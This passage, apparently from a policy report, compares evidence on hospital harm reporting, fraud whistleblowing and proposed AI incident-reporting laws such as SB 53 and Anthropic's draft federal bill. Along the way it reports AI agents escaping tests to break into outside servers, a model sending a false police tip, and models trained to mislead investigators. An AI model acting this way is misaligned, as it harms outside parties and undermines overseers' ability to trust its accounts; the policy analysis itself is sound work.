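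Classen, Resar and colleagues compared three ways of finding harm in 795 patient records from October 2004 (*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, 2011). In the most thorough method, trained reviewers search a record for clues, such as an antidote or an abnormal laboratory result, and a physician checks what they find. This method found 354 harmful events. An automated search of the codes hospitals assign at discharge found 35, and voluntary staff reports found 4.

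These add up to 393, Classen and colleagues' total, so either no two methods found the same event or the total counts some events twice. Either way, staff reports caught about 1% of the events. According to American Medical News (2011), two of the four events caught by staff reports had caused permanent harm, but none was a death.

The three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so neglect probably does not explain the poor result. However, three hospitals are a small sample, and five of the study's ten authors worked at the institute that developed the record-review method. A separate review of all the available information at one of the hospitals provides a partial check. It showed that record review had identified 94.9% of the harmed patients there, while voluntary reports had identified none.

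The gap between 14% and 1% probably comes partly from what each study counted. HHS OIG counted entries in specialised systems, such as infection-tracking logs, as well as general incident reports.

Both studies' percentages also leave out reports of near misses. If a nurse notices a wrong dose before the patient takes it and files a report, hospital managers may learn something valuable, but neither percentage rises. The studies measure how completely reports cover harm that has already happened, so they are a poorer guide to how well staff warn of future harm.

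### Why staff did not report

For each unreported event, HHS OIG asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported it. The table shows their explanations as a share of all 293 events, including the 14% that the systems captured.

| Administrators' explanation | Share of all events |
|---|---|
| Staff usually report this type of event but did not this time | 25% |
| There was no obvious error | 12% |
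| The harm was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| The harm was small, or staff had dealt with it | 11% |
| The event was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| Such events happen often | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient had left | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| No explanation | 2% |

Administrators thought that staff had not recognised most of the unreported events as something to report. Nurses and doctors tended to equate "incident" with "mistake", and they stopped reporting complications they saw every week. For the 25% of events that staff would normally have reported, administrators suspected that staff were short of time or assumed a colleague would file the report.

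Fear of blame does not appear in the table, but this is weak evidence that it played no part. Administrators were guessing at other people's motives long after the event, and a nurse who is afraid of her managers is unlikely to tell them so. Staff at the Washington control tower did tell investigators about fear of retaliation. Still, the hospital figures suggest that staff would miss a great deal even if nobody were afraid.

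Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. Falls are sudden and visible, and hospitals often focus their safety training on them. Several administrators worried that uneven reporting shifts money towards preventing falls and away from problems that develop slowly, such as blood clots.

Staff would have reported 38% of the harm if they had reported everything that administrators considered clearly reportable. Getting them to report the rest depends on changing what they think a report is for. Yet none of the 34 hospitals where HHS OIG interviewed administrators kept a list of events that staff had to report. The hospitals told staff to report all safety problems, and staff had to decide what counted as one.

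An AI company could easily make the same mistake. Whistleblower protection helps an engineer who knows an event is serious but is afraid to report it. If the engineer in the invented case of 3 March mistakes the agent's login for an ordinary bug, she instead needs a short list of events to report, such as any contact between a test agent and an outside server, whether or not it did damage.

AI staff may report a larger share of the incidents they see than hospital staff do, because an agent's login to someone else's server is fairly easy to recognise in a log, whereas harm from treatment can look very much like the disease being treated. But AI staff see an incident only if somebody looks. Reviewing a random sample of test transcripts would serve the same purpose as reviewing patients' records, and would also let a company estimate what share of its incidents staff had reported.

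### What had changed ten years later

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, and published the results in July 2025. Of the 266 events for which hospitals responded, they had captured 94, or 35%. They had missed 49%, and HHS OIG could not tell whether they had captured the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The share captured was therefore between 35% and 51%, compared with 14% ten years earlier. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm.

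This improvement is weak evidence that staff had become better at reporting, because the second study counted events that hospitals captured in any surveillance system. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals flagged 54% of the captured events through record reviews and 40% through real-time patient monitoring. Hospitals may have improved mainly by relying less on people to file reports.

The reasons staff missed events had hardly changed. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and they could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Only 8% were events that staff thought their systems should have captured. Several hospitals required a report only if an event led to serious injury or death, a threshold much like the one in SB 53.

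Hospitals corrected few of the problems they did know about:

| Patients who left hospital in | Captured events with enough information | Investigated | Led to changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | 40 | 28 | 5 |
| October 2018 | 48 | 17 | 11 |

Hospitals investigated a smaller share of events in the second study, but their investigations led to changes more often. The numbers are small, and the second study counted staff training and closer monitoring as improvements, while the first counted changes to policy. In both studies, fewer than a quarter of these events led to a change. When hospitals chose not to investigate, they often said the harm was a known risk of the treatment.

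### When hospitals must report to government

The same sample provides a rare measurement of how often organisations comply with a duty to report. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) checked the 94 captured events against federal and state reporting rules. Fifteen had to be reported, and hospitals had reported five of them. State rules covered eight events, and hospitals reported one. Two of the seven not reported to the states had contributed to a patient's death.

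Hospitals already knew about all 15 events, so detection was not the problem. Some hospitals misread the criteria. One decided that a patient had arrived with an infection, although HHS OIG's physicians found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission. Others could not tell whether anyone had sent a report. Medicare can reduce payments to hospitals that do not routinely report certain infections, but the possible penalty did not ensure compliance.

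Fifteen events are too few to estimate the reporting rate precisely, and a simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 58%. HHS OIG also counted "don't know" as not reported, which may understate how much hospitals reported. But its earlier study also found low reporting. Of the 293 events in the 2008 sample, 35 met state criteria for a mandatory report, and hospitals reported only three events to the states.

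AI developers may comply more often than hospitals, because there are few of them and a concealed incident would attract far more attention than a single infection. But it is harder to judge whether a model's deception "materially increased catastrophic risk" than whether a hospital infection is reportable, and hospitals got the easier question wrong without necessarily intending to hide anything. An employee who knows the facts could correct such a mistake, but only if she knew the criteria better than the person who applied them.

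### How people discover fraud

A hospital nurse's report is usually about an accident, whereas an AI employee who believes that managers are hiding a danger is more like an accountant who suspects fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys its members about frauds in which people abused their jobs to enrich themselves. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases that members investigated in 143 countries and territories between January 2024 and September 2025.

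Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Multiplying 43% by 55% suggests that employees' tips uncovered about 24% of the frauds. The true figure may be a little higher, because 14% of tips were anonymous and some of those probably came from staff.

Tips were not particularly fast, however. Frauds uncovered by a tip had typically lasted 12 months, the same as those uncovered by internal audit. Automated transaction monitoring found frauds after about 7 months, and surveillance after about 6. The types of fraud may differ, since a monitoring program is best at finding the patterns it was set up to detect. Still, the figures give no evidence that employees' tips usually come earlier than good routine checks. Their main advantage is finding frauds that the checks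 miss.

Most of these cases also differ from a concealed AI incident in who benefits. In 90% of the cases, someone stole from their employer or misused its resources, and an employer generally wants to know about that. A week before a release, an AI company may prefer not to hear that a test is unsafe. Judging by ACFE's figures, this could delay detection. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees. Senior people have more power to hide things, and staff probably have more to lose by accusing them.

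### Why hotlines may look better than they are

Frauds lasted a median of 12 months at organisations with a hotline and 17 months at those without, according to ACFE, although another graphic in the same report gives 11 and 17. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* found a similar gap four years earlier, at 12 and 18 months. The gap alone does not show that a hotline shortens frauds by about five months.

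However, organisations with hotlines differ from those without them in many other ways. In the 2026 survey, 85% of the larger organisations had a hotline, compared with only 24% of those with fewer than 100 employees. The larger organisations were also far more likely to have internal auditors, staff training and a fraud department, any of which could have shortened the frauds. Competent management could also have shortened them, and might be why a company has all of these measures.

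ACFE examined 18 such controls, and 17 of them went with shorter frauds. The table shows five.

| Control | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | 8 months | 16 months |
| Code of conduct | 12 months | 18 months |
| Managers certify the accounts | 12 months | 18 months |
| Hotline | 12 months | 17 months |
| Independent audit committee | 12 months | 15 months |

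Organisations with a code of conduct detected fraud six months sooner than those without one, a larger gap than the hotline's five months. A document that tells staff how to behave seems unlikely to make that much difference. More likely, organisations without a code also lack many other things. If so, some of the hotline's gap probably has the same cause. The survey cannot show how much, because it compares organisations one control at a time.

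Training raises a similar problem. ACFE claims that employees at organisations with fraud awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a successful tip, because 71% of employee whistleblowers worked at such organisations and 29% did not. But 67% of all the organisations in the survey trained their employees, so most whistleblowers would have had training even if it made no difference. After allowing for that, the figures imply that employees' tips were about 1.2 times as common at organisations with training:

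(71 ÷ 67) ÷ (29 ÷ 33) ≈ 1.2.

The survey also leaves out undetected frauds, so judging a hotline only by how quickly frauds are caught can make it look harmful when it helps. Suppose a company has ten frauds. Auditors find four, each 10 months after it began, and miss the other six, so the median duration of the detected frauds is 10 months. The company then sets up a hotline, and tips reveal five of the remaining six, each 30 months after it began. The company now knows about nine frauds instead of four, but the median duration has risen to 30 months.

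Confounding therefore probably makes hotlines look better than they are, while the missing frauds could make them look worse. The survey doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Fraud by the company itself

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines cases closer to that of an employee who accuses her employer. It covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identifies who revealed each one. Among the cases that someone outside the company's management revealed, employees accounted for 17%, more than any other single group. Auditors accounted for about 10% and the SEC, the regulator, for about 7%.

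The 17% that employees revealed is also a share of detected frauds, not of all frauds. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), by the same three economists, estimates how many frauds go undetected. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them unusually closely. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the extra frauds that were found show how many normally stay hidden. The economists concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times.

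Multiplying the two figures suggests that employees publicly reveal about 6% of frauds at large companies. This is only a rough guide because the studies define fraud differently. It also leaves out frauds that companies stopped after an employee complained internally, since those would not have become public.

Stubben and Welch (2020) studied those internal complaints in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, using records of more than a million reports from a firm that runs internal hotlines for US public companies. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. All the companies compared had a hotline, so differences between companies with and without one can't explain the result, as they could in ACFE's survey. But employees may use a hotline more when managers listen, and those managers might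 also avoid lawsuits in other ways. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a high number of reports isn't a bad sign than that reporting prevents lawsuits.

Whistleblowers seem to help once a case reaches the authorities. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call and colleagues (2018) compared US enforcement cases with and without an employee whistleblower. Cases with a whistleblower began sooner and ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences. Whistleblowers may have supplied evidence that regulators could not have found themselves. They may also have come forward mainly in the worst or clearest cases, which would have led to heavy penalties anyway. The study measured the speed of enforcement, which can be quick even if the fraud has been running for years.

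### What changes in the law can show

A change in the law is a fairer test than a comparison of hotlines, because companies do not choose when it happens. Researchers can compare affected organisations with barely affected ones, before and after the change. Differences in management quality matter much less if they stay the same throughout.

*Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares companies newly exposed to whistleblower laws with companies already exposed to similar state laws because state pension funds held their shares. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which lets the SEC pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases, changed less for the second group. Accounting fraud fell at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. The financial crisis could still have affected the two groups differently, and the effects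 of rewards and protection are hard to separate because the same law included both.

*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) isolates those costs by using increases in state unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the government after benefits rose. This supports the assumption that people consider what they could lose by disclosing, and that some dangers go unreported because people would lose too much. The study does not measure how many dangers go unreported for this reason, and a safety engineer with valuable shares in an AI company stands to lose far more than unemployment benefits could replace.

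Financial rewards, as well as protection, may lead more employees to report fraud. In health care, a federal law often lets employees sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees revealed 41% of frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where such suits are rarely available. Health care differs from other industries in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one based on a change in the law.

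### The studies compared

In the table, completeness is the share of dangers that reports cover. Speed is how early a danger becomes known or the authorities act on it, and correction is whether anyone then fixes or prevents it.

| Study | Bears on | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG, 2012 | Completeness; correction | Strong on completeness, with a national sample and an independent count of harm; weak on correction, with 40 events |
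| Classen and colleagues | Completeness | Moderate: independent count of harm, but only three hospitals |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | Completeness; correction | Moderate on completeness, though it does not isolate staff reports; weak on correction |
| HHS OIG, 2025, on mandatory reports | Completeness of organisations' reports to government | Weak to moderate: direct check, but only 15 events |
| ACFE, 2026 | Completeness; speed | Weak on both: detected frauds only, and organisations with hotlines differ from the rest |
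| Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010 | Completeness | Moderate for detected frauds at large companies; weak for all frauds |
| Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024 | Completeness of detection by anyone | Moderate: depends on Andersen's clients being typical |
| Stubben and Welch | Correction | Weak to moderate: all companies had hotlines, but management quality may explain the result |
| Call and colleagues | Speed of enforcement; correction | Weak to moderate: whistleblowers may choose the clearest cases |
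| Berger and Lee | Correction, through deterrence | Moderate: uses a change in the law |
| Heese and Pérez-Cavazos | Completeness, through willingness to report | Moderate: uses changes in benefits, but cannot count unreported dangers |

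## The case for mandatory incident reporting, and the objections

The case for making AI companies report incidents usually has four steps:

1. Developers hold most of the information about what went wrong.
2. A company that reports a failure bears the cost alone, while its rivals share the benefit.
3. Companies that are free to choose will therefore report too little.
4. So the law should require them to report.

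*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents that did not trigger California's law. Companies evidently report some failures even when the law doesn't require it.

### Who has the information

A developer that runs its own model can usually find out most about an incident, as Anthropic did when it searched its transcripts.

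This is much less true of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer never sees the logs. Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should therefore extend along the supply chain, to companies that build products from a model and companies that use those products. They point to University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. If somebody released such a worm, the model's developer might not know until it was publicly reported.

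### Who pays for a report

Suppose five developers each have one incident a year that the others could learn from. Reporting it costs $5 million in legal fees, investigations and bad publicity, and saves each of the other four $2 million by helping them avoid the same failure. If all five report, each pays $5 million, gains $8 million and ends up $3 million ahead. But a company that stays silent still gains $8 million if the others report, and it saves $5 million whatever they do, so a company that considers only its own finances never reports. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever reporting costs a company more than the company itself gains from it.

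A few companies that deal with each other every year can sometimes solve such a problem by agreement. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement between Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An agent that breaks into an outsider's server fits none of these categories neatly, although the flaw that let it out might count. The institute found it unclear how companies use the agreement in detail. An agreement like this also leaves out non-members, such as the server's owner.

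### The voluntary disclosures of 2026

In July, OpenAI told the public a day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, although by this argument it should have kept quiet. The argument leaves out several reasons to be candid. A company may want a reputation for honesty, expect its staff to object to a cover-up, or think the truth will come out anyway.

The last reason probably mattered to OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence that companies will report voluntarily, since most of the affected organisations would probably never have found out otherwise. But Anthropic made it when the industry was facing questions about escaped agents, and might have disclosed less under less scrutiny. Nobody knows how many incidents other developers found and did not report.

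The shortcomings of voluntary reporting are clearer in what companies reveal. GovAI says the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. For example, METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine when OpenAI learned what it knew.

Some advocates of AI safety measures have preferred voluntary reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) argued that encouraging voluntary reports would give the US government high-quality data while preserving valuable uses of AI. Aviation shows that voluntary reports can be numerous and useful, but pilots who file them get protection from penalties in return, and AI companies have had no comparable incentive.

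### Why a shortfall doesn't prove that a duty works

California's duty to report took effect in January 2026, and none of the year's well-known incidents is publicly known to have come to light through it. GovAI takes this as a sign of gaps in the rules. A sceptic could conclude instead that reporting duties achieve little, and could add that US hospitals reported only 5 of 15 events they were required to report. The Californian evidence is weak either way, because officials decided that the largest incident fell outside the law, so the duty has hardly been tested.

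A duty also needs a large enough penalty, and California's maximum fine of $1 million is probably too small to deter concealment by itself.

Another argument for mandatory reporting is that it gives legislators evidence without requiring them to decide first how companies should build models. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, describes the "evidence dilemma" legislators face. If they regulate AI too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave society exposed to serious risks. This argument holds even if several companies are candid, because voluntary reports come mainly from those companies and may give a misleading picture of the industry.

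### What a better duty would cover

GovAI's September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations. The table sets each beside a problem from 2026 that it could have reduced.

| Recommendation | Problem in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | State laws mostly require death, injury or enormous damage |
| Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | Most of the known incidents happened during tests |
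| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach did not examine what OpenAI knew and when |
| Require more reliable ways of tracing agents | Hugging Face detected an attack but could not tell who was behind it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Anthropic could find old intrusions only because it had kept its transcripts |
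| Pilot safe harbour arrangements | Lawyers have reason to advise against candid reports |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | An Anthropic model submitted real visa applications in May and again in August |

The recommendations on near misses and on testing depend on each other. A duty that covered tests but required an injury would have missed all of these incidents, and a duty that covered near misses but only in released products would have missed most of them. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) shows how quickly expectations changed. It argued that frontier AI was as critical to national security as nuclear power or aviation and needed a legally mandated incident regime, but the regime it proposed was for deployed systems. By the summer of 2026, the most serious known incidents were happening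 before deployment.

OpenAI itself asked for part of this change on 21 August 2026, when it called on California to amend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, so that the law would cover models still in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that no other major laboratory had yet asked for changes to the law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already proposed a federal framework in June that would write recent and pending state laws into national law, an approach OpenAI called "reverse federalism".

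The August request is narrower than GovAI's proposals. OpenAI wants developers to monitor for serious incidents, which it defines as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would qualify, and the invented login of 3 March might too, if the file the agent copied was confidential. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would not qualify, because the model used a public form and didn't bypass any security controls.

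The passage quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* also calls for monitoring but does not mention reporting. Monitoring would address the delay in detecting incidents, which was the longer delay in the known cases. But unless California also widened the definition of a critical safety incident, a company could detect a break-in promptly and still have no duty to tell the state.

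Matias and Zhang want reporting rules to cover more companies as well as more kinds of events. In a memo on New York's RAISE Act, they argue that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for agents, because the danger depends on how autonomously an agent acts, which tools it has and where it is deployed. By early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments.

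This is a good argument about where future incidents could happen, but the practical difficulties are considerable. Extending the duty from frontier developers, a handful of companies with security teams, to everyone who deploys an agent could cover a dentist's office that uses one to book appointments. Matias and Zhang propose infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome, and common standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows. They also warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. A report that relies on the model's explanation of what it did may therefore give the wrong cause.

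### Candid reports can become evidence in court

As Hoefer notes, a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor, and a company's lawyers can advise it to say nothing if reporting is voluntary. A legal duty to report doesn't remove this problem, because lawyers can still advise the company to say as little as the form allows.

The usual reply is a safe harbour. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests a kind of bond, which each developer would pay in advance and get back in instalments as long as it took part in good faith. A bond rewards participation without taking anything from victims. But somebody has to judge good faith, and a company that omits an embarrassing fact may look as cooperative as one that had none to report.

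The effect of a safe harbour depends on its scope. Suppose the supplier in the 3 March case sues the developer. Under a narrow rule, the supplier could not use the developer's report to the regulator as evidence, but it could still demand the logs and question the engineers. The supplier would be about as well off as if the developer had never written the report. Under a broad rule, reporting would excuse the break-in itself, and a company could run careless tests knowing that reporting promptly would protect it.

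The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of policy proposals published in June, says that complying with a federal regime should not by itself give a company immunity or a safe harbour under state law.

Evidence from aviation indicates that limited immunity encourages reports, but that immunity covers only the regulator's penalties and does not stop passengers from suing an airline. It is still unclear whether a company would write more frankly if courts could not read its reports, so GovAI's suggestion of pilot programs makes more sense than a permanent rule.

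### A low threshold could produce too many reports

If companies had to report every near miss, officials might overlook a serious warning among hundreds of trivial ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as any event that could have caused harm but did not. This definition works for research, but as a legal test it could cover almost every time a model misbehaves. The October federal guidance is more practical because its test is whether an agent came close to breaching the limits its operator had set.

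The volume of reports seems manageable. Anthropic's review found unauthorised access in about one in 23,500 test runs, with an average of two such runs per incident. If five developers each ran a million similar tests a year, the same rate would produce about 213 such runs and 106 incidents a year, or two incidents a week. Ten near misses for every incident would add about three reports a day. By comparison, NASA's aviation reporting system received about 290 a day in 2023. However, the rate for other kinds of test could be far higher, and the number of near misses is pure assumption.

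A regulator could also ask for less detail about less serious events. The table shows one possible arrangement.

| Event | Example | What the company sends |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, or an imminent danger of it | An agent switches off a hospital's power supply | Notice within 24 hours, then a full report with the root cause |
| An agent breaches its limits and reaches an outside system | The login of 3 March | A short report within 15 days |
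| A near miss | The same attempt fails because the password has expired | An entry in a quarterly summary |

Large developers could add near misses to the risk summaries they already send California. The tiers are untested for AI. Aviation is good evidence that an agency can receive and screen large numbers of reports, but the 2025 collision near Washington shows that the agency must also look for patterns in them.

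### Reports could leak security details

If an agent gets out of its test environment, a good report explains how, perhaps before other developers have fixed the same weakness. A regulator's archive of such reports would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services.

The standard reply is to restrict access to the reports. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law. Anthropic's framework would do the same at the federal level and share reports with relevant agencies and national laboratories. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* also emphasises getting timely information to the right recipients.

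NASA's record of protecting pilots' identities is encouraging, but few spies want that information. No AI regulator has yet had to protect a large collection of incident reports that spies would want, so the argument that one could do so relies on the system's design, not on experience. Secrecy can also keep other developers from detecting attacks. After the Hugging Face breach, other developers found their own intrusions because they knew what to look for. A regulator could reduce the conflict between secrecy and warning by quickly telling developers which traces to search for in their logs and withholding the method of attack until they had fixed the flaw.

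### Agencies may not know what to do with the reports

An official who cannot interpret an agent's logs may file away a serious report and forget it. In the Hugging Face case, much of the outside analysis came from METR and Redwood Research. The Carnegie report describes how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will shape California's system for years, and says the state needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. One of its writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, a small sign that the state can recruit people who know the subject.

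In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that the federal government has far more regulatory capacity than any state. He doubts, for example, that Illinois could run a complicated auditing programme for technology companies based elsewhere. He also argues that agencies need years to build expertise and should therefore start before they urgently need it. If so, agencies' lack of expertise is a reason to begin collecting reports now, since staff learn to assess incidents partly by assessing them.

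This is plausible, but the argument is about institutions in general, and nobody has shown that a regulator of AI incidents improves in this way. Under the bill Bullock discusses, the Commerce Department would do the work, and Bullock himself notes that the Commerce Secretary has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Expertise doesn't guarantee action either. The FAA had plenty of expertise, and that wasn't enough to ensure it acted.

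### State rules could conflict

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government's aim of replacing a patchwork of state laws with one framework to reduce the burden on companies. For incident reporting, that burden is still small. CSIS finds that the most ambitious state proposals failed, while more modest ones, close to what the industry already did, became law. The three state laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, and a company can meet both California's and New York's reporting deadlines by following the shorter one.

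The objection that state rules will conflict is stronger as a forecast than as a description of current law. If California starts requiring reports of near misses and New York starts requiring reports of incidents involving small open models, a company could need three different procedures for one event. A federal standard would prevent this, but it would also stop states from lowering a reporting threshold that turns out to be too high.

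### The federal bill that Anthropic drafted

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Anthropic confirmed that day that it was circulating the text, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would override state rules on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Developers would instead report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

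Anthropic's June framework had set a condition for this. It said Congress should not override state law unless it enacted a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Some of the framework's proposals on incidents go further than SB 53:

- Companies would have to report the theft of a covered model's weights even if nobody was injured.
- The 15 days would start when a company discovered the incident or facts that would give it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. This would make it harder for a company to wait until it was certain.
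- Fines for failing to report would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

The framework covers only companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In this respect it is narrower than SB 53, whose reporting duty also applies to smaller frontier developers.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that a common federal standard for incident reporting makes sense if it is generally stronger and broader than what states can achieve. He said the draft lets states keep their whistleblower laws, child protection rules and common-law liability. It also requires a report when a model breaks containment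 and gains access to outside systems. On that description, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach, though California did not require it to.

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said the draft also fell short of existing state laws on reporting timelines, internal use and the types of risk it covers. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes his comments in a collection of reactions. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the draft concentrated power in a single agency and could stop states from passing stronger laws.

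Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised the bill's rigidity. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and with state laws preempted, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Such rigidity would be a serious weakness in an incident-reporting law, because SB 53's first year suggests that legislators may set the threshold badly at the first attempt. Bommasani et al. (2025) recommended that policymakers build in ways to revise such thresholds.

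Many of the critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. But according to Hashim, that bill would also override the California, New York and Illinois laws. The two sides therefore disagree more about what Congress should offer in exchange for taking over incident reporting than about whether it may do so. The bill's June discussion draft allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, whereas the state laws cap the total at $1 million to $3 million.

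Bullock considers it a reasonable compromise to replace state laws on auditing, transparency and incident reporting with robust federal equivalents. He opposed the June draft because it would have overridden much more. He called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Bores rejects any provision that stops states from passing future laws. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, accepts that Anthropic has reason not to trust the Trump administration with wide discretion, but thinks this is a reason to leave more power with the states.

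Cimino has called the language on state laws "not precise enough" and said that Anthropic will rewrite it. The changes he described would clarify that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's capacity to shut down a model. He did not offer to return incident reporting to the states, though he said Anthropic was considering stricter federal requirements for it.

A federal duty to report need not displace the state duties. The same company could send similar letters to Washington, Sacramento and Albany at little extra cost, and SB 53 already lets California accept a federal standard that is at least as strict as its own. Pre-emption would stop the state from deciding whether the federal standard is strict enough. Cimino's main practical argument is that some members of Congress will not vote for a law unless it limits regulation. Thezvi replies that the politics have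 moved towards stronger rules and that safety advocates no longer need to accept that bargain.

The outcome would also affect employees. Bullock notes that California's whistleblower law already protects people who report violations of federal law, so an engineer there would still be protected if she reported that her company had concealed an incident from the Commerce Department. But if the federal definition left out an event that a state would otherwise have covered, she could not rely on that protection when reporting its concealment.

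## How an industry-wide channel for employees could be built

Requiring companies to report incidents does not establish where their employees can report what they know. An engineer in California may have to choose among her employer's hotline, the Attorney General, a federal agency and the European AI Office, each with its own conditions. An industry-wide channel would give staff at every AI company the same way to report. It could be a government whistleblower office that investigates tips and pays rewards, a confidential body that collects reports of hazards and publishes lessons but cannot punish anyone, or a set of company channels that auditors or outside reviewers check against a common standard.

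### What 30 whistleblowers did

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines how whistleblowers behaved in 30 cases from 15 industries, dating from 1978 to 2020. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, which works with US whistleblowers, and one from Wikipedia. They researched each case using interviews, news reports and academic work.

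| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they accused | At least 90% |
| Made their first report outside it | 50% |
| Made their last report outside it | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Had fear of retaliation as a deterrent | 43–83% |
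| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The ranges reflect missing information. The lower figure counts every unclear case as a "no" and the higher one counts it as a "yes".

People doubted that anyone would act about as often as they feared retaliation, so a channel that protects people but does little with their reports would solve only part of the problem. The shift from internal to external reports suggests that many people report externally after an internal report has failed. According to *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards had first tried to resolve the matter internally.

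Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only well-known cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. An employee whose manager fixes the problem the same week rarely becomes famous, so the study probably overstates how often people end up outside the organisation. It may also overstate retaliation, since a dismissal makes a better news story. The sample is also small. Even if it were representative, the 17 confirmed cases of retaliation would give a simple 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 74% for the retaliation rate.

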